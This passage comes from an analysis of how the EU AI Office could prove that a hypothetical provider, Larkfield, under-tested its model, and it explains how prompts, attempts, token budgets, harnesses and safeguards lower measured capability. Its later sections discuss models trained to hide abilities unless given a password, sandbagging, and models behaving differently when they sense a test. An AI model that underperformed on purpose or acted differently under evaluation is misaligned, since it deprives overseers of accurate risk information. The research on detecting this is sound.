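Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers are a separate ground for a fine. Suppose the Office asks Larkfield directly about safeguards, and Larkfield replies that it conducted a state-of-the-art evaluation without mentioning that the safeguards were on. The Commission could then fine Larkfield for the misleading answer without deciding what the state of the art was. Larkfield could defend "state-of-the-art" as an opinion, but the omission would be much harder to defend.

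If Larkfield also kept few records, the Commission might prove a failure to document the test, but not how bad the test was. The July 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but these powers concern AI systems rather than models. If Larkfield sells a chatbot built on its own model, the Office could inspect the company over a suspected breach involving the chatbot, but using that inspection to build a case about the model would invite a legal challenge.

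Insiders are therefore valuable. An engineer's message recommending a second run without the safeguards would help the Commission more than anything in the public report. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission about the model's provider. The general complaints tool excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so an outside researcher who spots a suspicious score cannot use it to report Larkfield.

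### Establishing the state of the art on a given date

Once it had the logs, the Commission would have to establish what the field knew how to do in October 2026. It could use dated papers, published harnesses and guidance from evaluation institutes. Other providers' internal methods are not public, although the AI Office receives reports from providers that have signed the Code.

The Commission can use such confidential material under the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It would have to give Larkfield every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, with secrets removed, and would normally have to let Larkfield's outside lawyers and technical experts see the full versions. But a public harness from six months before the release is much better evidence of what Larkfield should have done than a competitor's secret method.

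The choice of date is open to dispute. Larkfield would want the Commission to judge the test by the methods available on the day of release. The Commission could argue that the duty continues as long as the model is on the market, so later methods count too. Under the procedural regulation, the five-year limit for fines on continuing conduct runs from the day the conduct stops, but that rule doesn't settle whether a single weak test counts as continuing conduct. A cautious Commission would rely only on sources from before the release, and would leave out any so recent that a diligent company might have missed them.

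Larkfield's best defence is that the Act also requires "standardised" protocols and tools, and that a public benchmark is standardised. It could add that it followed the benchmark's published instructions, which specify one prompt and one run. The Commission would reply that the tools must reflect the state of the art as well, and that instructions for comparing models may not be suitable for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

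The Commission can avoid much of this argument by showing that every serious candidate for the best method includes something Larkfield left out. It does not have to identify which candidate is best. One laboratory may prefer fine-tuning and another may prefer many attempts, but if both also test a version of the model that does not refuse, Larkfield cannot use their disagreement to defend omitting that test.

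This strategy works only for obvious failures. If Larkfield had switched off the safeguards, used a published harness and allowed ten attempts, but had not fine-tuned the model, the Commission would have to show that fine-tuning was necessary. Qualified experts would disagree about whether it was.

### Kalkar and the three German grades

German courts have dealt with this problem for decades. In its Kalkar decision of 8 August 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a statute that allowed authorities to license a nuclear reactor only if the applicant had taken the precautions necessary under the "state of science and technology". A lower court, hearing a challenge to a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, doubted among other things whether parliament could leave the standard so open. The Constitutional Court upheld the statute. It reasoned that a fixed safety rule would fall behind as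 engineers learned more, while an open phrase requires authorities to apply current knowledge and so protects people better.

The decision also explained three phrases that German statutes use for different grades of strictness:

| Phrase | What the authority must establish |
|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | The prevailing opinion among practitioners |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | What is necessary, suitable and avoidable at the front of technical development, even if practitioners do not yet generally accept it |
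| State of science and technology | The precautions that the latest scientific knowledge requires, even if engineers cannot yet build them, in which case the authority must refuse the licence |

The Code's "best practice" is close to the lowest grade. Its "state of the art" corresponds roughly to the middle one, although the reference to the forefront of research brings it closer to the highest. The Constitutional Court explained that under the middle grade, an authority has to enter into the experts' disputes and cannot simply adopt the majority's opinion. By the same reasoning, the AI Office could not just count how many providers test as Larkfield does, but would have to decide which experts were right. Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in its 1985 Wyhl judgment, also about a nuclear plant, that courts should not replace the authority's assessment of such scientific questions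 with their own.

These decisions are good evidence that an open technical phrase can work in law, but they arose under a licensing system. A reactor operator could not start without a licence, so unresolved doubts about safety counted against the applicant. Larkfield needs no licence, and in a case about a fine, such doubts count in its favour. German nuclear authorities could also rely on a standing commission of reactor experts, a committee that wrote detailed nuclear standards, and inspection bodies with long experience testing industrial equipment. AI evaluation has few comparable institutions, and its methods are much newer.

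### Data security under the GDPR

Cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, are closer to Larkfield's because authorities punish companies after the event. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to take appropriate security measures, "taking into account the state of the art", the cost and the risk. In 2018 the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg fined the chat platform Knuddels EUR 20,000 after hackers stole passwords that it had stored as readable text. Experts can argue about which of several good ways to protect stored passwords is best, but the authority did not have to choose, because Knuddels had used none of them.

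Attackers took customer data from British Airways in 2018. In 2020, while the GDPR still applied in Britain, the country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the airline GBP 20 million. The regulator listed measures the airline could have taken, including tighter limits on access and multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password). It found that none would have been excessively expensive, and some were available in the Microsoft operating system the airline already used.

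The Commission could make a similar argument against Larkfield. If the product team uses a good harness and many attempts to measure the coding skill it advertises, the company had a better method available when it ran its safety test.

The burden of proof is different under the GDPR, though. In a 2023 case about a hack of the Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But it also held that when victims claim damages, the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. This follows from the GDPR's general principle that organisations must be able to demonstrate compliance. The AI Act has no equally broad principle, although its documentation duties and the rule for providers outside the Code have a partly similar effect.

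Security regulators also benefit from a large body of published guidance. In Germany, for example, the industry association TeleTrusT publishes a regularly updated handbook on the state of the art in IT security. Regulators can point to measures that have worked in thousands of organisations, and a data theft often reveals exactly what was missing.

AI evaluation has some agreed minimum practices, but what counts as a good method changes within months. A weak test also has no visible effect by itself. If Larkfield's benchmark missed a dangerous ability, nobody may notice until someone uses that ability, and perhaps not even then.

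### Showing that the test fell short

The simplest charge against Larkfield is that it never tried to get past its own safeguards, although Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to conduct and document adversarial testing. This charge does not depend on the disputed phrase. Larkfield could answer that the benchmark consists of hostile requests and that it kept the safeguards on to see whether they worked. But if the test measured how often the model refuses, Larkfield cannot also present the 22 per cent as a measure of what the model can do.

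Officials can also rely largely on documents to show that the test fell short of the state of the art. They would compare Larkfield's log with the public sources and list what was missing, such as repeated runs and tests of a version without safeguards. They would not have to prove harm, because the duty concerns how the provider evaluates its model. Larkfield might still argue that its model is so weak that a better test would have made no difference. The AI Office's strongest reply would be to run that better test itself.

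Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model in two situations. It can do so to assess compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Under the first condition, even a provider that hands over complete logs of a terrible test can argue that the Office has all the information it needs. The second has no such limit, so the Office would be safer relying on it, but it would then have to explain which systemic risk it was investigating.

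Once the Office has grounds for an evaluation, it can obtain extensive access. Under the European Commission's procedural regulation, a decision requesting access can cover the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

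The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, after considering any shared ownership and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Larkfield may object that an expert is not independent. Such objections could be common, because many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that build them.

A rerun is persuasive only if it recreates the conditions of October 2026. If evaluators switch off the safeguards on the original version, allow ten attempts with a harness published that spring, and get a score of 61 per cent, they will have strong evidence that Larkfield's test was inadequate. If they need a technique published in December to reach the same score, they will have shown that the model is dangerous, but not that Larkfield should have known it in October. If they get only 25 per cent, there may still be a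 breach, but it is probably less serious. If Larkfield has deleted the original version, nobody can repeat the test.

### Proving fault

To fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently". Other measures do not depend on fault. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens formal proceedings. It therefore needs less proof to do this than to fine the provider for a poor test.

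The Court of Justice held in its 2023 Deutsche Wohnen judgment that a company is at fault, for the purpose of GDPR fines, if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the law. The regulator need not show that management knew about the conduct. The Court has not yet had to decide what fault means under the AI Act, but it would probably take a similar approach because it borrowed the GDPR test from competition law.

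The evidence against Larkfield would include internal warnings, better methods used elsewhere in the company, and the phrase "state-of-the-art evaluation", which shows that the company knew the required standard. In its defence, Larkfield could point out that no official document specified how many attempts to allow, and perhaps that a respected competitor had tested in the same way. These points would be a weak excuse for leaving the safeguards on, but a reasonable one for allowing ten attempts instead of twenty.

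A German case suggests how a court might treat such an excuse. In 2019 the federal data protection authority fined the telecoms company 1&1 EUR 9.55 million under Article 32, because callers could obtain customer data by giving a name and date of birth. In 2020 the regional court in Bonn upheld the finding of a breach but cut the fine to EUR 900,000. It considered the company's misjudgement avoidable but understandable, because call centres had no binding requirements for identity checks.

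Published guidance would weaken this kind of defence, because a provider that ignored it could hardly claim that it didn't know what the Commission expected. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, mentioned guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

### The hearing and the appeal

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Larkfield its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review all Commission decisions under the Act, so Larkfield can challenge a fine there. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

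In competition cases, the EU courts leave the Commission some discretion over complex assessments. But since the Tetra Laval judgment of 2005, they have also checked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. If judges apply the same approach to the AI Act, a rerun that other evaluators can reproduce will be stronger evidence than a statement that most experts disapprove of Larkfield's method.

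Larkfield could also challenge the phrase itself, arguing that nobody should pay a penalty under a rule whose meaning they could not foresee. The EU courts accept open wording in penalty cases if a company could have worked out its meaning with professional advice. Any competent adviser would have told Larkfield to test without safeguards, so this argument should fail. It would be much stronger if the case were about fine-tuning, where even the best advisers disagreed.

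A final judgment could also come years after Larkfield had withdrawn the model, and would then serve mainly as a precedent for other providers. The Commission is unlikely to run out of time to impose a fine, because the five-year limit restarts whenever it takes an investigative step, such as requesting information, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

### The staff needed to bring a case

Building this case takes people who can read evaluation logs, know which methods existed on a given date and can rerun a test well. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough such people. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk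 duties.

The chairs praised the Office's existing staff but warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI. They proposed a foresight unit to do this. Without one, the Office would have to reconstruct the state of the art for each case. They also criticised the Commission's recruitment rules and cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model. The institute approaches candidates directly, including on trips to California, pays technical staff well above the usual government rates, and hires quickly.

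Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts now assists the Office and the national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has since become the Office's lead scientific adviser. The July 2026 amendments also require "adequate resources" for the Office, but they give no figure and make the resources subject to the normal budget procedure.

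Outside experts can run tests and give opinions, but officials still have to notice that a score looks suspicious and know which logs to request. A small team could prove the case against Larkfield as it stands, because it would need only the log to establish that the safeguards were on. It would take far more expertise to catch a provider that ran a more respectable test with weaknesses hidden in the choice of tools or the number of attempts.

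## How a weak evaluation understates what a model can do

The tools and the number of attempts are only two of the settings that can change a model's score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats settings, tools and limits on computing as part of the description of the system under test. Readers need these details to interpret a score.

Most mistakes in these settings lower the score. A model that breaks into a practice server without finding a shortcut has the ability to do so. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions, run out of time or needed a tool it didn't have. A low score therefore shows only that the model can do at least that much. How close the score comes to the model's full ability depends on the evaluators' effort.

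### Prompts

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A model prompted to work step by step can write down a partial result and build on it, while a model prompted to answer straight away can't write out intermediate steps first.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the prompt affects the scores of six models on seven benchmarks. It compared the plain prompt used for HELM, a public leaderboard, with four other ways of prompting. Using each model's best prompt raised average accuracy by about 6 percentage points and changed the models' ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

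Some of the individual changes were much larger. On a benchmark of medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 21.0 per cent with a plain prompt to 35.3 per cent with a better one, while o3 Mini, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt, went only from 34.0 to 34.7 per cent. The plain-prompt scores therefore made o3 Mini look far better at this work, when the two were about equal. Nearly all the gain came from telling the models to reason step by step, and automated searches for still better prompts added almost nothing on average. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones usually reason without being told to, so plain prompts probably understate their abilities less.

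### Repeated attempts

A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in fifty. If a model's success rate is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which evaluators call pass@k.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that failing one attempt doesn't make failing the next more likely. These assumptions do not hold when attempts fail for a common reason, such as a missing tool, a misleading prompt or a fact the model doesn't know, or when evaluators apply one average success rate to tasks of very different difficulty. The table gives three invented sets of tasks. The model solves 5 per cent of each set on a single attempt, but its chances of success are spread differently across the tasks in each set.

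| Attempts allowed | Every task has a 5% chance | Half the tasks have a 10% chance, half have none | One task in twenty is certain, the rest are impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves in general that, for a given average success rate, shared conditions and hidden differences between tasks can make pass@k lower than it would be if attempts were independent, but never higher. A provider that allowed one attempt therefore cannot use the formula for independent attempts to work out pass@50, and has to run the fifty attempts.

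Repeated attempts by real agents are often not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the independence assumption on repeated runs and found systematic violations. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra got each task of one type right on either all three attempts or none, so the second and third attempts solved no additional tasks of that type.

In other tests, results vary widely between repeated attempts. *Bank-World* (2026) gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the Opus model never solved 8 of the tasks, always solved 6, and solved the other 11 some of the time. Its score is 68 per cent if one success in eight is enough and 24 per cent if all eight attempts must succeed. In the same setting, the Gemini model scored 76 per cent by the first rule and zero by the second, so which model scores higher depends on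 the rule.

A bank that wants a dependable assistant should count only consistent success. An attacker often needs only one success, provided that he can fail without much loss and can tell when he has succeeded. A hacker usually knows whether he has got into a system, although his failed attempts may alert the defenders. Someone with fifty different recipes for a toxin may have no safe way to find out which one works.

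*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models gain from being told whether each answer is right. The models could submit answers repeatedly to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmitting raised their scores by 25 percentage points with this feedback, but by only 9 without it.

### Larger token budgets

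Models read and write text in tokens, which are typically a little shorter than a word. Evaluators usually cap the tokens or steps an agent may use on each task to keep tests affordable and comparable. These caps did little harm while agents stopped making progress early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake.

In March 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published evidence that this had changed for hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, describes how each organisation ran part of its private test collection on models released before November 2025 and others released that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed earlier work so that long attempts would fit within the amount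 of text a model can handle at once. Irregular did something similar.

Success rates rose with the token budget for both groups of models, but rose more for the newer ones, which benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget increased from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

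AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. If a doubling adds three points, then starting from a budget of 10 million tokens, the first three points take another 10 million, the next three take 20 million, and the three after that take 40 million. Even so, an average attempt at the 50-million limit cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $10,000, a small sum for a company that can afford to train a model with systemic risk.

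AISI acknowledges that the study covers only hacking, cannot fully separate the harness's contribution from the model's, and includes too few runs to give precise success rates. The study's example of a model going from 5 per cent success to 30 per cent is hypothetical.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later extended the approach to other fields. Some benchmarks responded strongly to larger budgets:

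| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software projects) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve tasks. Still, the pattern is a reason not to require a huge budget for every test. Evaluators of software projects already allow a lot of computing, so doubling it barely helped. In medicine, the models stopped improving almost at once under this set-up. On AISI's hacking tasks, by contrast, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget gave only a lower limit on what they can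 do.

A model's score also depends on how evaluators divide the computing budget. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget for one long attempt among ten short ones, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent, and three of the newer models did worse, because a hard mathematical problem needs a long uninterrupted attempt.

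A token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need more computing for tasks that take a skilled person longer. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The budget also has a large effect on a model's measured time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million.

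Testing a model with a small token budget does not always understate its ability by much. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens. With those models, the evaluators' main problem was a shortage of harder tasks.

### One model on two harnesses

A harness controls an agent's memory as well as its tools. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, shows how much this can matter. Its turn-based games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, and the score takes into account how many actions the model needs compared with human players.

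In September 2026 ARC Prize published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which in Astra's case preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter.

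ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of effort. The gap between the harnesses is 45 points when both use high effort and 36 when both use maximum effort. The table also shows that the effect of one setting can depend on another. Raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter, where Astra had almost nothing left to gain. On the Standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

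The harness that produced the lower score was also more expensive to run. The 62.7 per cent run cost about $26,000, and the 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000. An agent that remembers its earlier reasoning does not have to repeat it, and Astra used about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter across the games it solved with both harnesses.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the cause in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had a record of its recent moves but not of the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages instead of deleting them raised its score on the public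 games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the press, including TNW's own earlier coverage, for comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison credited the new model with an improvement that was partly due to the test.

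Each harness is valid for its purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard one to compare companies' models under the same minimal conditions and the other to measure how well a model does with its developer's own features. The higher score is the relevant one for assessing danger, because OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so an attacker with an ordinary account would have them too.

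### Refusals and safeguards

With safeguards on, a test of dangerous ability measures a mixture of what the model can do and what its training and the provider's filters allow. Extra attempts may not help, because a model that refuses once will often refuse every time.

Many test protocols count a refusal as a failure. *ThunderSync* (2026), which trains software agents, groups refusals and exhausted budgets with the agent's own mistakes. This makes sense for measuring usefulness, since a customer gains nothing from an agent that refuses the job. But in a test of dangerous ability, the same rule understates what a model can do if it has the knowledge but refuses to use it.

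Evaluators cannot tell from the score alone how large the error is. Larkfield's model solved 44 of 200 items and refused 120. Its true score without safeguards could be anywhere from the reported 22 per cent, if it could have solved none of the refused items, to 82 per cent, if it could have solved them all. Larkfield can narrow that range only by testing a version that does not refuse.

Few public measurements compare the same leading model with safeguards on and off, because outside researchers can seldom turn the safeguards off. Attackers look for ways around safeguards, and a provider cannot tell how strong they must be until it knows what the model can do without them. Providers therefore have reason to test the unprotected model, even if they object that the public will only ever use the protected version.

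Partial refusals are harder to spot than open ones, because the model may just give a vague answer or leave out the decisive step. *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Britain and the United States, therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts of failed runs. It also says that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals.

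### Faulty copies of the model

Evaluators can also test a degraded version of a model without knowing it. To save memory, engineers often store a model's weights with less numerical precision, which can make it slightly less capable. Software bugs or a wrongly formatted conversation can reduce its performance more. The company that hosts the model may also limit how much text it can handle at once. A larger budget does not fix these problems, and they are hard to detect from an average score.

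The International Network recommends a small trial run and a comparison with the developer's published scores. This works for an outside evaluator if the developer tested a sound copy. A provider testing its own model before release has no published scores, but it can compare the test copy with the version it intends to sell.

### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that it learns the expected format and stops avoiding the subject. A few examples may be enough to bring out an ability the model already had, but a large set may teach it a new one. In that case, the result shows what an attacker with similar data and access could train the model to do.

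AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that evaluators can get too high a score if they tune a model or prompt on the same tasks they later use to test it. They have to set some tasks aside for the final test.

Fine-tuning is especially important when a model might be underperforming on purpose. *The Elicitation Game* studied this problem with models trained to hide their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers tried to uncover that ability without the password by prompting, by fine-tuning and by altering the models' internal activity while they ran.

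On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, many of the methods worked, and combinations worked better. The researchers also built a second kind of model with a stronger lock. The methods were less effective on it, but combinations still uncovered much of its hidden ability. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew that a hidden ability was there and could check whether they had found all of it. An evaluator testing a commercial model doesn't know whether it has a hidden ability and can't check whether all of it has been found. The experiment also does not show how often commercial models sandbag, if they do so at all.

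Giving a model more attempts doesn't correct for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately answers wrongly can do so fifty times in a row and score the same as one that doesn't know the answer.

A model can also behave differently if it notices signs of a test, such as an artificial company name or a suspiciously tidy computer network. Even without any wish to deceive, it might be more cautious or treat the task as a puzzle instead of a real attack. Some models remark in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, and evaluators can report how often this happens. But a model may react to the signs without mentioning them, and the International Network describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research question. Making the test more realistic should help, but running the same artificial test for longer probably won't.

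### Why the less skilled tester looks safer

Suppose Larkfield and a rival have models of equal ability, and each has promised stronger protection for any model that can handle two-hour hacking tasks. Larkfield allows 2.5 million tokens per task and reports a horizon of 40 minutes. The rival allows 50 million and reports four hours. AISI obtained both figures for a single model. The rival must delay its release and strengthen its safeguards, while Larkfield can go ahead. Both companies ran the same tasks and reported the results truthfully, but Larkfield's model looks safer only because its evaluation was weaker.

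A provider in this position has little reason to improve its evaluations. Skilled evaluators cost money and are more likely to find something that delays a release. A regulator that used headline scores to decide whom to investigate would start with the rival.

Requiring both companies to use identical settings would remove the difference in this example, but not in general. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and Astra still scored 37 points lower with it than with the other harness. A common set-up may suit one model and lower another's score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a range of budgets, which would reveal Larkfield's small budget but not a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, because those can lower the score at every budget.

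Larkfield could be found in breach of Article 55 even if it reported its result honestly, but officials might never open a case. They would expect a result of 40 minutes from a fairly harmless model, and without the test settings they could not tell whether the model or the test was weak.

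## What providers do when the rule leaves the method open

Larkfield, the invented provider, may have run its weak test because its engineers didn't know a better method, because they lacked the staff or computing budget to use one, or because its managers were content with a low score. Under open wording, providers without safety expertise may plausibly fall back on whatever test is easiest to run, but a company with excellent evaluators may also stop early if a higher score would delay a release. The cause determines what would help, since published guidance is useful to a company that doesn't know what to do but does little for one that would rather not find out what a better test would show.

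### Three causes of weak evaluation

Good elicitation is hard to learn from the legal texts. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code calls for risk tiers, thresholds and quantitative indicators but gives "insufficient operational guidance" on turning them into a working system.

Researchers with no product to release also under-elicit models. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, describes this problem in published research and lists publication timing, access to models and reporting practices as possible causes, none of which involves a wish to make models look safe. The errors can be large. The paper reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, showed in 2024 that the choice of elicitation mattered much more than the model version on certain agent tasks.

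Providers are less and less able to plead ignorance, though. AISI, for example, has published its measurements of what larger token budgets add. Mätzler describes the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative, so providers also had time to ask what the Office expected.

A lack of computing power is seldom a good explanation for a weak hacking test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large training runs, cites comments suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A thousand attempts at AISI's hacking tasks, at about $10 each, would add 0.05 per cent to the cost of a model that took $20 million to train.

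Skilled people are harder to find. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, uses the example of testing whether a model could help a biology novice engineer a pathogen. Building that test could take specialists in prompting and biology, classified data, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A young company may not be able to hire these specialists before its next release.

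For companies that have signed the Code, however, a shortage of resources for safety tests is partly a management decision, as when a provider assigns hundreds of engineers to its product and two to its safety tests. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing for the people responsible for systemic risk.

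The third cause is that a provider can gain from a low score. Thurnherr and colleagues call this a conflict of interest and say its size depends partly on the kind of risk and whether outsiders can verify the result. There is some evidence that commercial pressure affects safety promises more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold, and that some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that voluntary safety commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them.

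None of that shows that anyone manipulated a test. Dropping a promise to pause may even weaken the incentive to do so, because the company then loses less from a high score.

In practice the causes overlap. Managers who benefit from low scores have little reason to hire someone who knows how to get higher ones, and after a few years the company really doesn't know how.

### Evidence that would tell the causes apart

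The most useful comparison is between two teams in the same company. If Larkfield's product team uses a good harness and many attempts, somebody at the company knows how to test a model. An inspector could then check whether the safety team asked for the same tools. If the company refused because of cost, that would suggest a problem with resources or priorities. If the safety team never asked, the two teams may not talk to each other.

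Another clue is which results the staff checked twice. Engineers who want an accurate answer investigate surprisingly low scores as well as surprisingly high ones. If the staff reran every test that came out high and none that came out low, they were biased towards low scores, whether they knew it or not.

This kind of selection can have a large effect even when every run is sound. Suppose a provider has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 per cent of a test. The model's true rate is 52 per cent, and results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A single run has about a 34 per cent chance of falling below 50. If staff repeat the test until a result falls below 50, up to three runs in all, the chance of getting such a result rises to about 72 per cent.

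Readers of a report cannot see such choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that providers shape a model's safety profile when they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, yet nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly right for signatories of the Code, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But a provider may not regard when it stopped testing as a key decision, and even if it did, the public would not see it.

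The AI Office could also run an experiment by offering every provider a free, well-built harness and some computing time. Companies that had lacked knowledge or money should accept, and their measured capabilities should rise. A refusal would suggest that the company preferred not to know its models' full capabilities, although it might also have sincere concerns about security. The Office could also check whether an unusual number of scores fall just below the thresholds that providers set for themselves. With so few providers, the pattern would have to be very strong to be distinguishable from chance.

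### What nine providers disclose

Almost all of this evidence is in providers' internal files, so outside researchers study what providers publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared eight providers' disclosures with the elicitation duties in Appendix 3.2 of the Code. For one leading model from each provider, it recorded which elicitation techniques the provider reported and, where possible, in which tests.

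The institute's July 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, adds Mistral and covers many more subjects. Experts graded risk assessment using six indicators, including dangerous-capability tests, elicitation and outside testing. The table shows both comparisons alongside the September 2026 list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Provider | Model compared in 2025 | Elicitation disclosed in 2025 | Risk assessment grade in 2026 | Signed the safety chapter |
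|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extra computing and attempts, harness, revised prompts, tools, helpful-only versions | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools, helpful-only versions, harness, prompting | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated attempts, harness, tools, prompting, time budgets | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Not mentioned | D+ | No |
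| xAI | Grok-4 | Not mentioned | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | F | No |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | F | No |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Not mentioned | F | No |
| Mistral | Not compared | Not compared | F | Yes |

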